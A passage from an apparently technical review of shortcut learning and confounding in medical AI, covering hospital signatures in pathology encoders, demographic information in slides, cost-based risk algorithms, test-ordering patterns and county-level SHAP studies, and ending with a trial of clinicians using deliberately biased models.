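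Very strong shortcuts cause a different problem, because UNMASK's screening step needs examples in which the pattern and the correct label disagree, and a perfect shortcut has none. The filter also discards patterns that occur in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that they define the label. At that threshold, it would discard "Reuters", which appears in nearly all the real articles in Verma's collection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes more generally that cases without the shortcut tend to be underrepresented in training data.

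An image version of UNMASK would be harder to build at almost every step. A line of code can't check for "pen mark" or "folded tissue", so the search would need a second image model as a detector, and that model could also rely on shortcuts. Removing the pattern would mean repainting tissue in the image, and a pathologist would have to confirm that the diagnosis still holds. There are also far fewer cases. The lymph-node study by Carretero and colleagues had 399 labelled slides, while UNMASK used 5,000 texts. Slides from one hospital are also not independent of one another.

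For tables, the first steps are easy. A pattern such as "median income below $40,000" is already a line of code, and a program can test thousands of them in seconds. The edit is the obstacle, because nobody can look at a county's row with a different income in it and say how many people there would have died of lung cancer. With text, a reader can confirm that a harmless comment is still harmless after "Muslim" becomes "teacher".

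## Audits of hospital signatures in pathology models

A hospital signature is the set of traces that staining, scanning, tissue handling and patient mix leave in a slide, and a pathology model can use it as a shortcut. Most collections record which hospital supplied each slide, so an auditor can use the hospital as a label and test for the signature without searching for it in a heatmap. A heatmap would miss a stain that covers the whole slide.

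The auditor first trains a simple classifier to predict the hospital, either from the images or from the lists of numbers a pathology encoder produces. If the classifier succeeds, information about the hospital is available to any model that reads the same input. The auditor then measures how much this information affects the real task, for example by testing a cancer model on hospitals absent from its training data.

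### Predicting the hospital from the slide

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, carried out both steps on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of more than 20,000 slides that many research groups use to train and test models. They took slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer and trained a network to identify the hospital each slide came from. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

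The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of this performance.

The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which shifts every image's colours towards a common standard. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and normalisation method, including conversion to greyscale. These methods change colour, but the hospitals' slides also differed in texture, meaning how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels.

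To compare the effects of stain and biology, Howard and colleagues took 69 breast cancer patients from one hospital and trained networks to pick out 23 of them. They varied how many of the 23 had tumours without oestrogen receptors, a difference visible in tissue, and how many had slides with hue, saturation and brightness raised by up to 5%. When all 23 had the colour change, the AUC was 1.00, and greyscale normalisation lowered it only to 0.934. Once the colour change was common, a larger biological difference no longer reliably helped the networks. Howard and colleagues conclude that staining and similar technical differences are the main source of the hospital signature. Their conclusion is plausible, because the experiment shows that a slight colour change is enough for networks to separate groups of patients, but the experiment doesn't identify which differences separate real hospitals.

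### Holding out whole hospitals

Cross-validation divides the patients into *k* groups, called folds, and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. If the split doesn't take hospitals into account, each hospital has patients in both the training and test data, so a model can raise its test score by recognising a hospital's stain.

Howard and colleagues' alternative, preserved-site cross-validation, puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold. Hospitals differ in their patients, so a careless division could leave one fold with nearly all the positive cases. An optimisation program therefore chooses the division that minimises

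Σ (Σ *m*ₛ꜀*n*ₛ𝒻 − *N*𝒻/*k*)², with the outer sum over classes *f* and folds *c*, and the inner sum over hospitals *s*

Here *m*ₛ꜀ is 1 if hospital *s* is in fold *c* and 0 otherwise, *n*ₛ𝒻 is the hospital's number of patients in class *f*, and *N*𝒻 is the total in that class. Take four hospitals and two folds:

| Hospital | With the mutation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 40 |
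| C | 30 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 30 |

Putting A with B and C with D gives 50 patients of each class in each fold, so the error is zero. Putting A with C gives one fold 70 patients with the mutation and 30 without, and the error is 4 × 20² = 1,600.

A model trained on hospitals A and B can still learn to use A's stain to predict the mutation, since 80% of A's patients have it. The method prevents this from improving the model's test score, but doesn't prevent the model from learning it.

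Howard and colleagues compared the two kinds of cross-validation on 58 outcomes, counting each combination of outcome and cancer separately. Holding out hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 outcomes that models could predict with ordinary folds, 20 were no longer detectable. Some of the larger changes were:

| Outcome | Cancer | Ordinary folds | Hospitals held out |
|---|---|---|---|
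| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucus-producing type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

A drop in performance alone doesn't prove that a model used the hospital signature, because a model that had learned only biology might also do worse on a hospital with an unfamiliar stain. But an unfamiliar stain should affect predictions of every outcome, and performance barely changed for outcomes with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade and the main breast cancer types. This pattern is the study's best evidence that some models were recognising hospitals.

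The count of 20 is less reliable because some mutations were rare, and AUCs below 0.5 suggest that the estimates for them are noisy. Howard and colleagues also chose a one-sided statistical test after seeing that most of the differences went the same way, which makes a fall more likely to count as significant.

The ancestry result matters for fairness because hospitals serve different populations, so a model that recognises the hospital can predict a patient's ancestry without any biological sign of it. In the breast cancer slides, the University of Chicago was the only hospital where most patients had African ancestry. Models tested with ordinary folds wrongly assigned African ancestry there significantly more often than models trained without that hospital's slides. This supports the explanation, but the comparison used 2,206 tiles from only 20 patients. Three of them had European ancestry,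 so all the false predictions of African ancestry must have come from those three. A test that treats their tiles as independent overstates the certainty.

### Hospital information inside an encoder

A network can pick up the signature without being trained to recognise hospitals. Dehkharghanian, Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, used 8,579 slides from 141 institutions in the same collection. They passed tiles through two networks of identical design and trained a small classifier to identify the institution from the output. DenseNet had been trained on ordinary photographs, and KimiaNet had been trained to distinguish cancer types on slides from this collection. For the 24 largest contributors, the classifier was correct 70% of the time with DenseNet's output and 86% with KimiaNet's.

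Fifty-seven of the institutions had supplied only one type of cancer, so recognising the institution would have helped KimiaNet classify cancers. Dehkharghanian and colleagues infer that it learned the signature as a shortcut. To check that KimiaNet's output wasn't just revealing the cancer type, they repeated the test within each type, and its advantage still averaged 14 percentage points. That advantage could also arise without a shortcut, because any network trained on tissue may represent the details of tissue images better than one trained on photographs, including stain details that it never uses to classify cancers.

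The hospital signature affected image search, which finds past cases that resemble a new one. Ten of 40 prostate cancer slides came from the University of Pittsburgh. Dehkharghanian and colleagues retrieved the five closest matches for each of these 10 slides. They expected about 10 of the 50 matches to come from Pittsburgh, but 43 did. A pathologist using such a tool would mostly see cases from the same laboratory, regardless of how similar the disease was.

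### The robustness index

Search results depend on which slides an encoder places close together. The robustness index measures whether disease or hospital determines this closeness. Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of a tumour tile, by the encoder's numbers, are:

| | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 5 | 3 |
| Healthy | 1 | 1 |

The original index, which de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen introduced in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, divides the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis by the number from the same hospital. Here that is 8/6, or about 1.33. A later version uses only neighbours that match in exactly one respect, because a tumour tile from the same hospital could be close for either reason:

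index = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

*SO* counts neighbours with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and *OS* counts neighbours with another diagnosis from the same hospital. In the example, *SO* is 3 and *OS* is 1, which gives 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Both versions add up the counts over all tiles before dividing, but their values are not comparable because only the later version has a maximum of 1.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten public encoders on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five centres. On these tiles, the original index could range from about 0.25 to 4. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When Phikon-v2 misclassified a tile, the tile's closest neighbours of the wrong class came from the same centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. This links the errors to the hospital, which is stronger evidence than showing that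 the hospital can be predicted.

### PathoROB and the current encoders

PathoROB is a public benchmark built around the later index. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published it in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026) and found robustness deficits in all 20 foundation models they tested. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, reports that the benchmark contains about 100,000 tiles covering 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. Simple classifiers identified the centre with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model classified a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had learned to associate the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

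Larger models with more varied training data did better, as did models trained on images together with text. Corrections applied after training reduced the errors without eliminating them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a drop in performance remained in the preprint's experiments even after stain normalisation combined with batch correction, which adjusts an encoder's output to reduce differences between hospitals. De Jong and colleagues had expected such difficulty because hospitals treat different patients, so the numbers that identify the hospital probably also carry information about disease. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the encoder itself can raise the index to around 0.9.

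Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 pathology encoders on 20,400 lymph-node tiles. The table gives the later index and the accuracy of predictions from each tile's nearest neighbours, weighting each class equally. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary images, is a control.

| Encoder | Tumour or healthy | Hospital | Robustness index |
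|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.842 |
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.375 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 |

The pathology encoders differ little in accuracy on tumours, but their index scores range from near 0 to above 0.8. Twelve of the 20 scored below DINOv2-B, so training on millions of tissue images can make the hospital signature more prominent relative to the disease.

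Grisi and colleagues tested whether the index predicts real errors by training simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis coincided more and more closely. Encoders with a higher index lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.92 on three datasets. This is good evidence that the index measures how susceptible an encoder is to the shortcut when the training data contain one.

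The index has flaws, however. On the lymph-node tiles it used the 11 nearest neighbours, and for every pathology encoder most tiles had no neighbour of either type that counts. Those tiles drop out of the score, and different encoders lose different tiles. Grisi and colleagues propose comparing distances instead:

margin = (*d*ₒₛ − *d*ₛₒ) / (*d*ₒₛ + *d*ₛₒ)

Here *d*ₛₒ is a tile's average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and *d*ₒₛ is its average distance to the five nearest tiles with another diagnosis from the same hospital. Virchow2's median margin was 0.20, so the same-hospital tiles were typically 1.5 times as far away as the same-diagnosis tiles. But the same-hospital tiles were at least as close for 12.9% of tiles with Virchow2, and for 99.3% with Hibou-L.

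Hospital-prediction accuracy may be enough to choose an encoder without either measure, because it ranked the encoders in almost exactly the reverse order of the index, with a correlation of −0.95. All three audits need hospital labels and would miss a confounder that nobody recorded.

A model with a low score may still work in some applications. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft-tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, including Virchow and a version of UNI. The models did particularly well when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

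### Demographic information in slides

If a model can predict ancestry only by recognising the hospital, it should fail when one laboratory prepares all the slides. *Predicting Patient Self-reported Race From Skin Histological Images with Deep Learning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,471 patients from several sites in New York whose slides a central laboratory had stained and scanned. The average AUC was 0.702, but part of this came from the mix of diseases. Haemorrhoids made up 61% of cases among Asian patients, largely because one site treated about half of those patients. When the researchers kept only inflammatory skin disease, skin cancers and benign skin conditions, the AUC for Asian patients fell from 0.795 to 0.570, while it stayed at 0.799 for White patients and 0.762 for Black patients.

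Pigment in the epidermis, the outer layer of skin, may explain what remained. Removing the tiles that contained epidermis lowered the AUC by about 0.05, and those tiles alone often predicted race as well as the whole slide did. So the epidermis carries much of the information, but other tissue carries some too.

The same group then extended the audit to 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, report these AUCs:

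| Attribute | Average over organs | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.970 (stomach) | 0.594 (pancreas) |
| Age group | 0.733 | 0.882 (breast) | 0.545 (pancreas) |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | 0.793 (skin) | 0.526 (pancreas) |

Comparing only patients with similar diagnoses lowered the averages by about 0.01 to 0.02. A stricter control, which trained models on small groups of patients with similar diagnoses, reduced the average for sex to 0.697. The same procedure with random groups gave 0.702, so most of that drop came from the training procedure.

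Some of this information is surely biological. Breast tissue, for example, changes with age as its glands shrink. The result for sex in stomach tissue is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest differences in cancer subtypes and in the stomach lining's response to infection, but these differences seem too weak to produce an AUC of 0.970. Even with central staining and scanning, clinics may also differ in how they take and preserve tissue.

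Caruso, in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, describes a Harvard-led study of four models and 20 cancer types that found performance disparities by race, gender or age in about 29% of diagnostic tasks. The study's senior author, Kun-Hsing Yu, attributes the disparities to models that extract demographic information and rely on it. The study's explanations also include small samples and differences in how common a cancer is, either of which could produce a disparity even in a model that never infers race.

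### Information that is available but unused

A separate classifier's success at predicting the hospital does not show whether a diagnostic model uses that information. Under the pooling formula for slide models, a stain that adds the numbers *d* to every tile changes the diagnostic score by *w*·*d*. This change can be zero even when the classifier detects *d* perfectly.

An auditor can remove *d* from the encoder's output, retrain the last layer and see whether diagnosis gets worse. If it does, the model may have used the hospital as a shortcut, or the signs of disease may partly coincide with *d*, so removing *d* also removes some of them.

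*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes shortcuts from overlap for age and sex in retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Sharma pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and the same sex, so that neither attribute predicts the diagnosis, and then repeats the removal of age and sex. A performance loss due to a shortcut should vanish among the pairs, while one due to overlap should persist. In one glaucoma collection, removing age and sex lowered the AUC by up to 0.09. There were too few pairs to match on sex as well as age, so Sharma matched on age alone and could no longer detect a loss.

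The test can miss a real overlap. In one check, Sharma planted an overlap that raised the ordinary loss from 0.022 to 0.081. However, the loss among matched pairs exceeded the control by only 0.004, below the test's stated resolution of 0.005. Finding a clear loss among the pairs is therefore more informative than finding none.

For hospital signatures, the equivalent would be to pair each tumour slide with a healthy slide from the same hospital. This is feasible for lymph nodes, where one hospital can supply both. It would be much harder when the task is to distinguish cancer types in The Cancer Genome Atlas, because 57 institutions supplied only one type and their slides could not be paired.

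## Case studies of population-data models

Hospitals affect the data in patient records as well as on slides. A patient's survival depends on both the illness and the hospital's care, so a model trained on survival learns the effects of both. The best-known example comes from a US project in the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. Neural networks predicted death best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method under test produced readable rules, and one rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually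 sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home some of the patients most at risk.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but abandoned the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

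Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They fitted an additive model with interactions:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one column, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of columns. The training procedure first fits the curves, which can take any shape, then selects pairs that explain the remaining errors. The final model had 46 curves and 10 surfaces, and plotting them shows the whole model. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here.

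Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means a higher risk than average. The table lists points on the age curve with the corresponding probabilities, assuming a baseline risk of 10% and all other terms equal to zero.

| Age | Value of the curve | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% |
| 70 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 12.0% |
| 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% |

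The plot again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk, as in the earlier project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which no one had noticed in the earlier project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not yet investigated. These two findings are more impressive than the asthma one, which everyone involved already knew about.

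A plot shows what the model does, but a reader needs medical knowledge to see that the asthma term is dangerous. Smaller oddities, such as the jumps in the age curve at 67 and 86, are harder to judge. Retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first jump. The second may occur because doctors treat patients differently at that age, or because the model fitted noise.

Reading every plot also becomes impractical as models grow. The same paper describes an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms and illustrates it with three patients, showing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk.

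### Redrawing a curve

An additive model is easy to edit because an expert can delete or redraw one term without changing the others. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool for making these edits on screen. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), the researchers used the tool with a physician on the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to average risk and replaced the age curve between ages 81 and 87 with a straight line. The original curve had raised the predicted likelihood of death by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87.

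The asthma edit makes the model safer, but it gives asthmatics average risk, and those without intensive care face a much higher risk. The data contain too few such patients to estimate how much higher. Related columns, such as chronic lung disease and wheezing, may also still reflect part of the pattern. The age edit is more doubtful. If doctors did treat patients over 85 less aggressively, those patients were in more danger, and smoothing the curve hides that.

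*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing variable and retraining, after which the asthma term would probably raise the predicted risk. This is the better repair when possible, but it requires records of the missing variable and enough asthmatics who received ordinary care.

### Predicting cost instead of need

The pneumonia model's fault was visible as a suspicious effect in a named column, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a fault that no column would have shown. The paper studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The algorithm was trained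 to predict the next year's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, with race excluded.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At each risk score *R*, they checked whether the two groups had the same average outcome *Y*:

average *Y* for Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* for White patients with score *R*

Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs but different health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, and measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed the same pattern. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their need.

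A SHAP explanation of this algorithm could have been accurate without revealing the problem. It would have attributed the predictions to diagnoses and past spending, which are sensible predictors of cost, and given race no score because race was not an input. Finding the problem required health data that the algorithm did not predict and a comparison between groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

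| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The paper's larger headline estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, based on their actual health in the year being predicted. A working algorithm can't use that information, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label alone can achieve.

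The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new label counts only diagnosed conditions, so people who see doctors less often may still look healthier than they are.

### When the order says more than the result

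Laboratory data also reflect doctors' decisions. A blood test ordered at three in the morning, for example, usually means that someone is worried about the patient, whatever the result. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel and colleagues, 2018) found that whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. For 118 of the 174 tests where the study compared the two, the timing of the orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

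Two other studies show how much more often sicker patients are tested. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in the fourth class of a standard severity scale had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first. In *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, 52.88% of the cases had a measurement of arterial acidity, compared with 11.75% of the controls.

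In the pneumonia data, most patients had a blood urea value of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The additive model lowered these patients' predicted risk. A SHAP score for "blood urea" would therefore mix kidney function with a doctor's decision not to order the test. A separate column showing whether the test was done would help distinguish the two.

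Test orders are good predictors as long as doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons, but the pattern would disappear if a hospital began testing everyone. Agniel and colleagues conclude that health records are unsuitable for many research questions unless analysts consider this context, which can itself be informative if they model care explicitly.

### Delphi-2M

Newer models take in a person's whole medical history, which gives such patterns more ways to enter. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted the design of the language model GPT-2 to health records. In their model, Delphi-2M, each token is a diagnosis or death instead of a fragment of a word, with further tokens for sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol. The model receives the person's age at each event and predicts a rate *λ*ₖ for every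 possible next event *k*. If the rates stay constant, the probability that nothing happens for a time *t* is

exp(−*t* × Σ *λ*ₖ)

The researchers trained the model on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort, and tested it on 1.93 million Danes without changing its parameters. In held-out UK data, its AUC for predicting the next diagnosis averaged about 0.76 across diseases, after accounting for age and sex.

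Delphi-2M received each person's medical record up to age 60 and generated the rest. In the first year, 17% of the generated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13% when using only age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct. Medical history therefore improves predictions of individual diagnoses, but much of their accuracy comes from age and sex alone.

Shmatko and colleagues explained the model's predictions by using SHAP and examining how it represents diseases internally. They report clusters of diseases that tend to occur together and effects on later health that change with time. They also report that the explanations exposed biases learned from the training data. Recruitment is one source of bias, because UK Biobank's records of childhood illness come only from people who survived long enough to enrol.

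A record with no entries may belong to a healthy person or to one who rarely sees a doctor. Delphi-2M receives artificial "no event" tokens, on average one every five years, to fill long gaps, but these don't distinguish the two cases. The Danish test is valuable because patterns peculiar to UK recruitment should not carry over to Danish data. It is less able to expose habits of diagnosis and recording that both countries share.

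### Models of counties and neighbourhoods

Area-level studies rarely have data on individual care or diagnoses, so researchers rely more heavily on SHAP to interpret the model. Recent examples include the lung cancer study by Hashtarkhani and colleagues and two papers from 2026. *Social Determinants of Health and Fentanyl Overdose Mortality Across US Counties* (Tiruwa, Ghimire and Shah, 2026) predicted each county's overdose deaths relative to the number expected for its population. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (Han, 2026) predicted how far broadband subscription in each census tract, a small statistical neighbourhood, fell below the national median.

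| | Lung cancer | Fentanyl | Broadband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with outcome data | 2,820 counties | 975 counties | 83,359 tracts |
| Predictors | 13 | 25 | 65 |
| Test data | A random quarter of counties | Five folds, with no geographic separation reported | Five regions, each held out in turn |
| Variation explained | 41.9% | 45.7% | 53.3% |
| Highest SHAP rankings | Smoking, home value, percentage Hispanic | Disability, high blood pressure, smoking, no vehicle | Income multiplied by education, income, no high-school diploma |

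The percentages in the fourth row aren't comparable because the tests differ in difficulty, and Han's is the hardest. Han used spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole areas so that a model cannot predict a tract from neighboring tracts, much as preserved-site cross-validation holds out whole hospitals. Han trained on four of five US regions and tested on the fifth, then repeated the test with single states and explained 52.5% of the variation. Han expects that random folds would have given more than 70%, but doesn't report testing this.

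Overdose deaths also cluster strongly. Tiruwa and colleagues report a Moran's I of 0.51, where values near 0 indicate a random map and values near 1 indicate strong clustering. Their 45.7% therefore probably overstates how well the model would predict a region outside its training data.

Han also removed 23 leaking variables, meaning columns that reveal the outcome. For example, the census survey that supplied the broadband rates also records whether a household has any internet subscription. A model with that column would predict broadband very accurately, and SHAP would correctly rank the column first. Income and education would then seem to matter little, as smoking did in the simulation once the model was given data on the damage smoking caused. Han acknowledges that removing the columns doesn't end all leakage, because most of the remaining predictors come from the same survey and can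 share its errors.

The top of Han's ranking also depends on which predictors the model includes. Han had created 14 extra predictors by combining existing ones, including the product of income and education, which ranked first. Removing all 14 left accuracy unchanged, but income moved into first place and its average SHAP value rose from 0.018 to 0.030. A reader who took the rankings as lists of causes would therefore name a different leading cause for each model.

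The source of a column's data also affects how to interpret an explanation. The smoking rates in both county studies come from PLACES, a federal dataset of modelled estimates based mainly on a survey. If the model behind those estimates used age or poverty to fill gaps, some of the importance attributed to smoking is due to age or poverty.

### Counties that are missing

The fentanyl study has a more serious selection problem. To protect privacy, the federal database hides any county with fewer than 10 overdose deaths. This removed 1,368 of the study's 2,351 counties, with an average population of 30,810. Tiruwa and colleagues suggest that the missing counties may lead them to underestimate the link between social conditions and deaths.

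Excluding counties with fewer than 10 deaths could also make a predictor's association with overdose deaths look stronger than it is. At the study's reference rate of 23.91 deaths per 100,000 people, a county of 30,810 people would be expected to have 7.4 deaths, so it appears in the data only if it has at least 1.36 times the expected number. A county of 287,288, the average size of those in the data, needs only 0.15 times the expected number. Small counties therefore appear in the data only when their death rates are high. Any predictor that is more common in small counties will seem to be associated with overdose deaths, even if the two are unrelated.

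This casts doubt on one of the paper's main results, that overdose mortality is 52.6% higher in counties without a psychiatrist, which Tiruwa and colleagues call "treatment deserts". These counties make up 64.9% of those missing from the data but only 12.9% of those in it. The 127 treatment deserts in the data may be unusual because they had enough deaths to appear. The comparison also does not adjust for poverty or smoking, so it does not support the paper's suggestion that a lack of treatment adds to other social risks.

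### From "predicts" to "influences"

All these studies state somewhere that their results are not causal, but they often use causal language anyway. Hashtarkhani and colleagues first explain correctly that a positive SHAP value raises the *predicted* mortality rate. In the same paragraph, they write that smoking, air pollution and population density "have a direct influence on LC mortality rates", while home values, Hispanic ethnicity and education "appear to mitigate" them. These later claims describe the disease rather than the model. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but the evidence for that comes from other research, not from the SHAP chart, which presents home values in the same way as smoking.

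Tiruwa and colleagues write that SHAP shows "which factors increase or decrease risk" and recommend expanding treatment first in the counties without psychiatrists. They also state in their limitations section that the study cannot prove cause and effect. Expanding treatment may well be right, but the recommendation needs support from evidence about treatment.

In *Applying Machine Learning and AI Explanations to Analyze Vaccine Hesitancy*, Lange and Lange (2022) warn that their linear regression cannot show what would happen if one variable changed in a particular county. They then present SHAP values from a random forest as the answer, because these give each variable's "impact" county by county. But SHAP values explain the model's prediction for each county, so they don't show what would happen if a variable changed there either. The two models also give different results for Hispanic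 population share. A larger share raises predicted vaccination in the regression, but in the random forest it does so only where Hispanics make up about 65% or more of the county.

Han's wording is the most careful of the four. The paper repeatedly describes factors as "associated with" the predicted gap and presents possible interventions as ideas to test. But it names one group of tracts "Affordability-Limited Severe", and the model has no data on broadband prices. The group has high poverty and low education, and the name presents one possible explanation as a description of the group.

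Epidemiologists call a version of this error the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which papers often print regression results. An analyst chooses adjustments to estimate the effect of one variable, and readers then interpret every other coefficient as an effect too. *Table 2 Fallacy in Descriptive Epidemiology* (Dharma, Fu and Chaiton, 2023) recommends running at least three algorithms and giving most weight to variables that several of them select. This is reasonable for describing associations, but agreement between algorithms cannot establish a cause. The three lung cancer models gave consistent rankings, but they were trained on the same columns, so a missing confounder could bias them all in the same way.

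Repeating the analysis in different populations is a stronger check. *Revisiting the social determinants of health with explainable AI* (2025) predicted deaths in surveys of older people in the United States, Europe and England. Demographic and socioeconomic factors were the most important groups in every survey, but the individual risk factors differed notably. A ranking of broad groups may therefore apply to other populations better than a ranking of individual factors.

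### How common are these problems?

Case studies can show how a problem arises, but not how often it occurs. The pneumonia and cost cases became well known because researchers found something wrong, and the area-level studies here are not a random sample of their field. Estimating how often authors use causal language without justification would require a random sample of papers, with several readers classifying each claim.

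Agniel and colleagues come closest to giving a rate, because they examined 272 tests instead of picking a striking one. But their 86% is a share of the tests in the records they studied, not the share of prediction models that go wrong. Some evidence on the cost label extends beyond the single algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues note that an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The label is therefore probably common, but the size of the resulting racial gap elsewhere is unknown.

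Most developers could look for such gaps if they had suitable outcome data. Han's model uses six columns on race and ethnicity and might help direct public money, but Han leaves checking its errors across racial groups for future work.

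## Studies of people who use explanations, and expert guidance

An explanation can correctly show that a model relies on the wrong thing and still not help, because the user may not notice. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, most participants did not reject the faulty model. Clinicians might do better with medical images, since they know which parts of an image matter.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

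The most direct test is a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), which the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease.

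Each clinician judged two cases without AI to set a baseline, then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of those six cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. For the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density indicates age.

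Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would recover less than two thirds of the lost accuracy.

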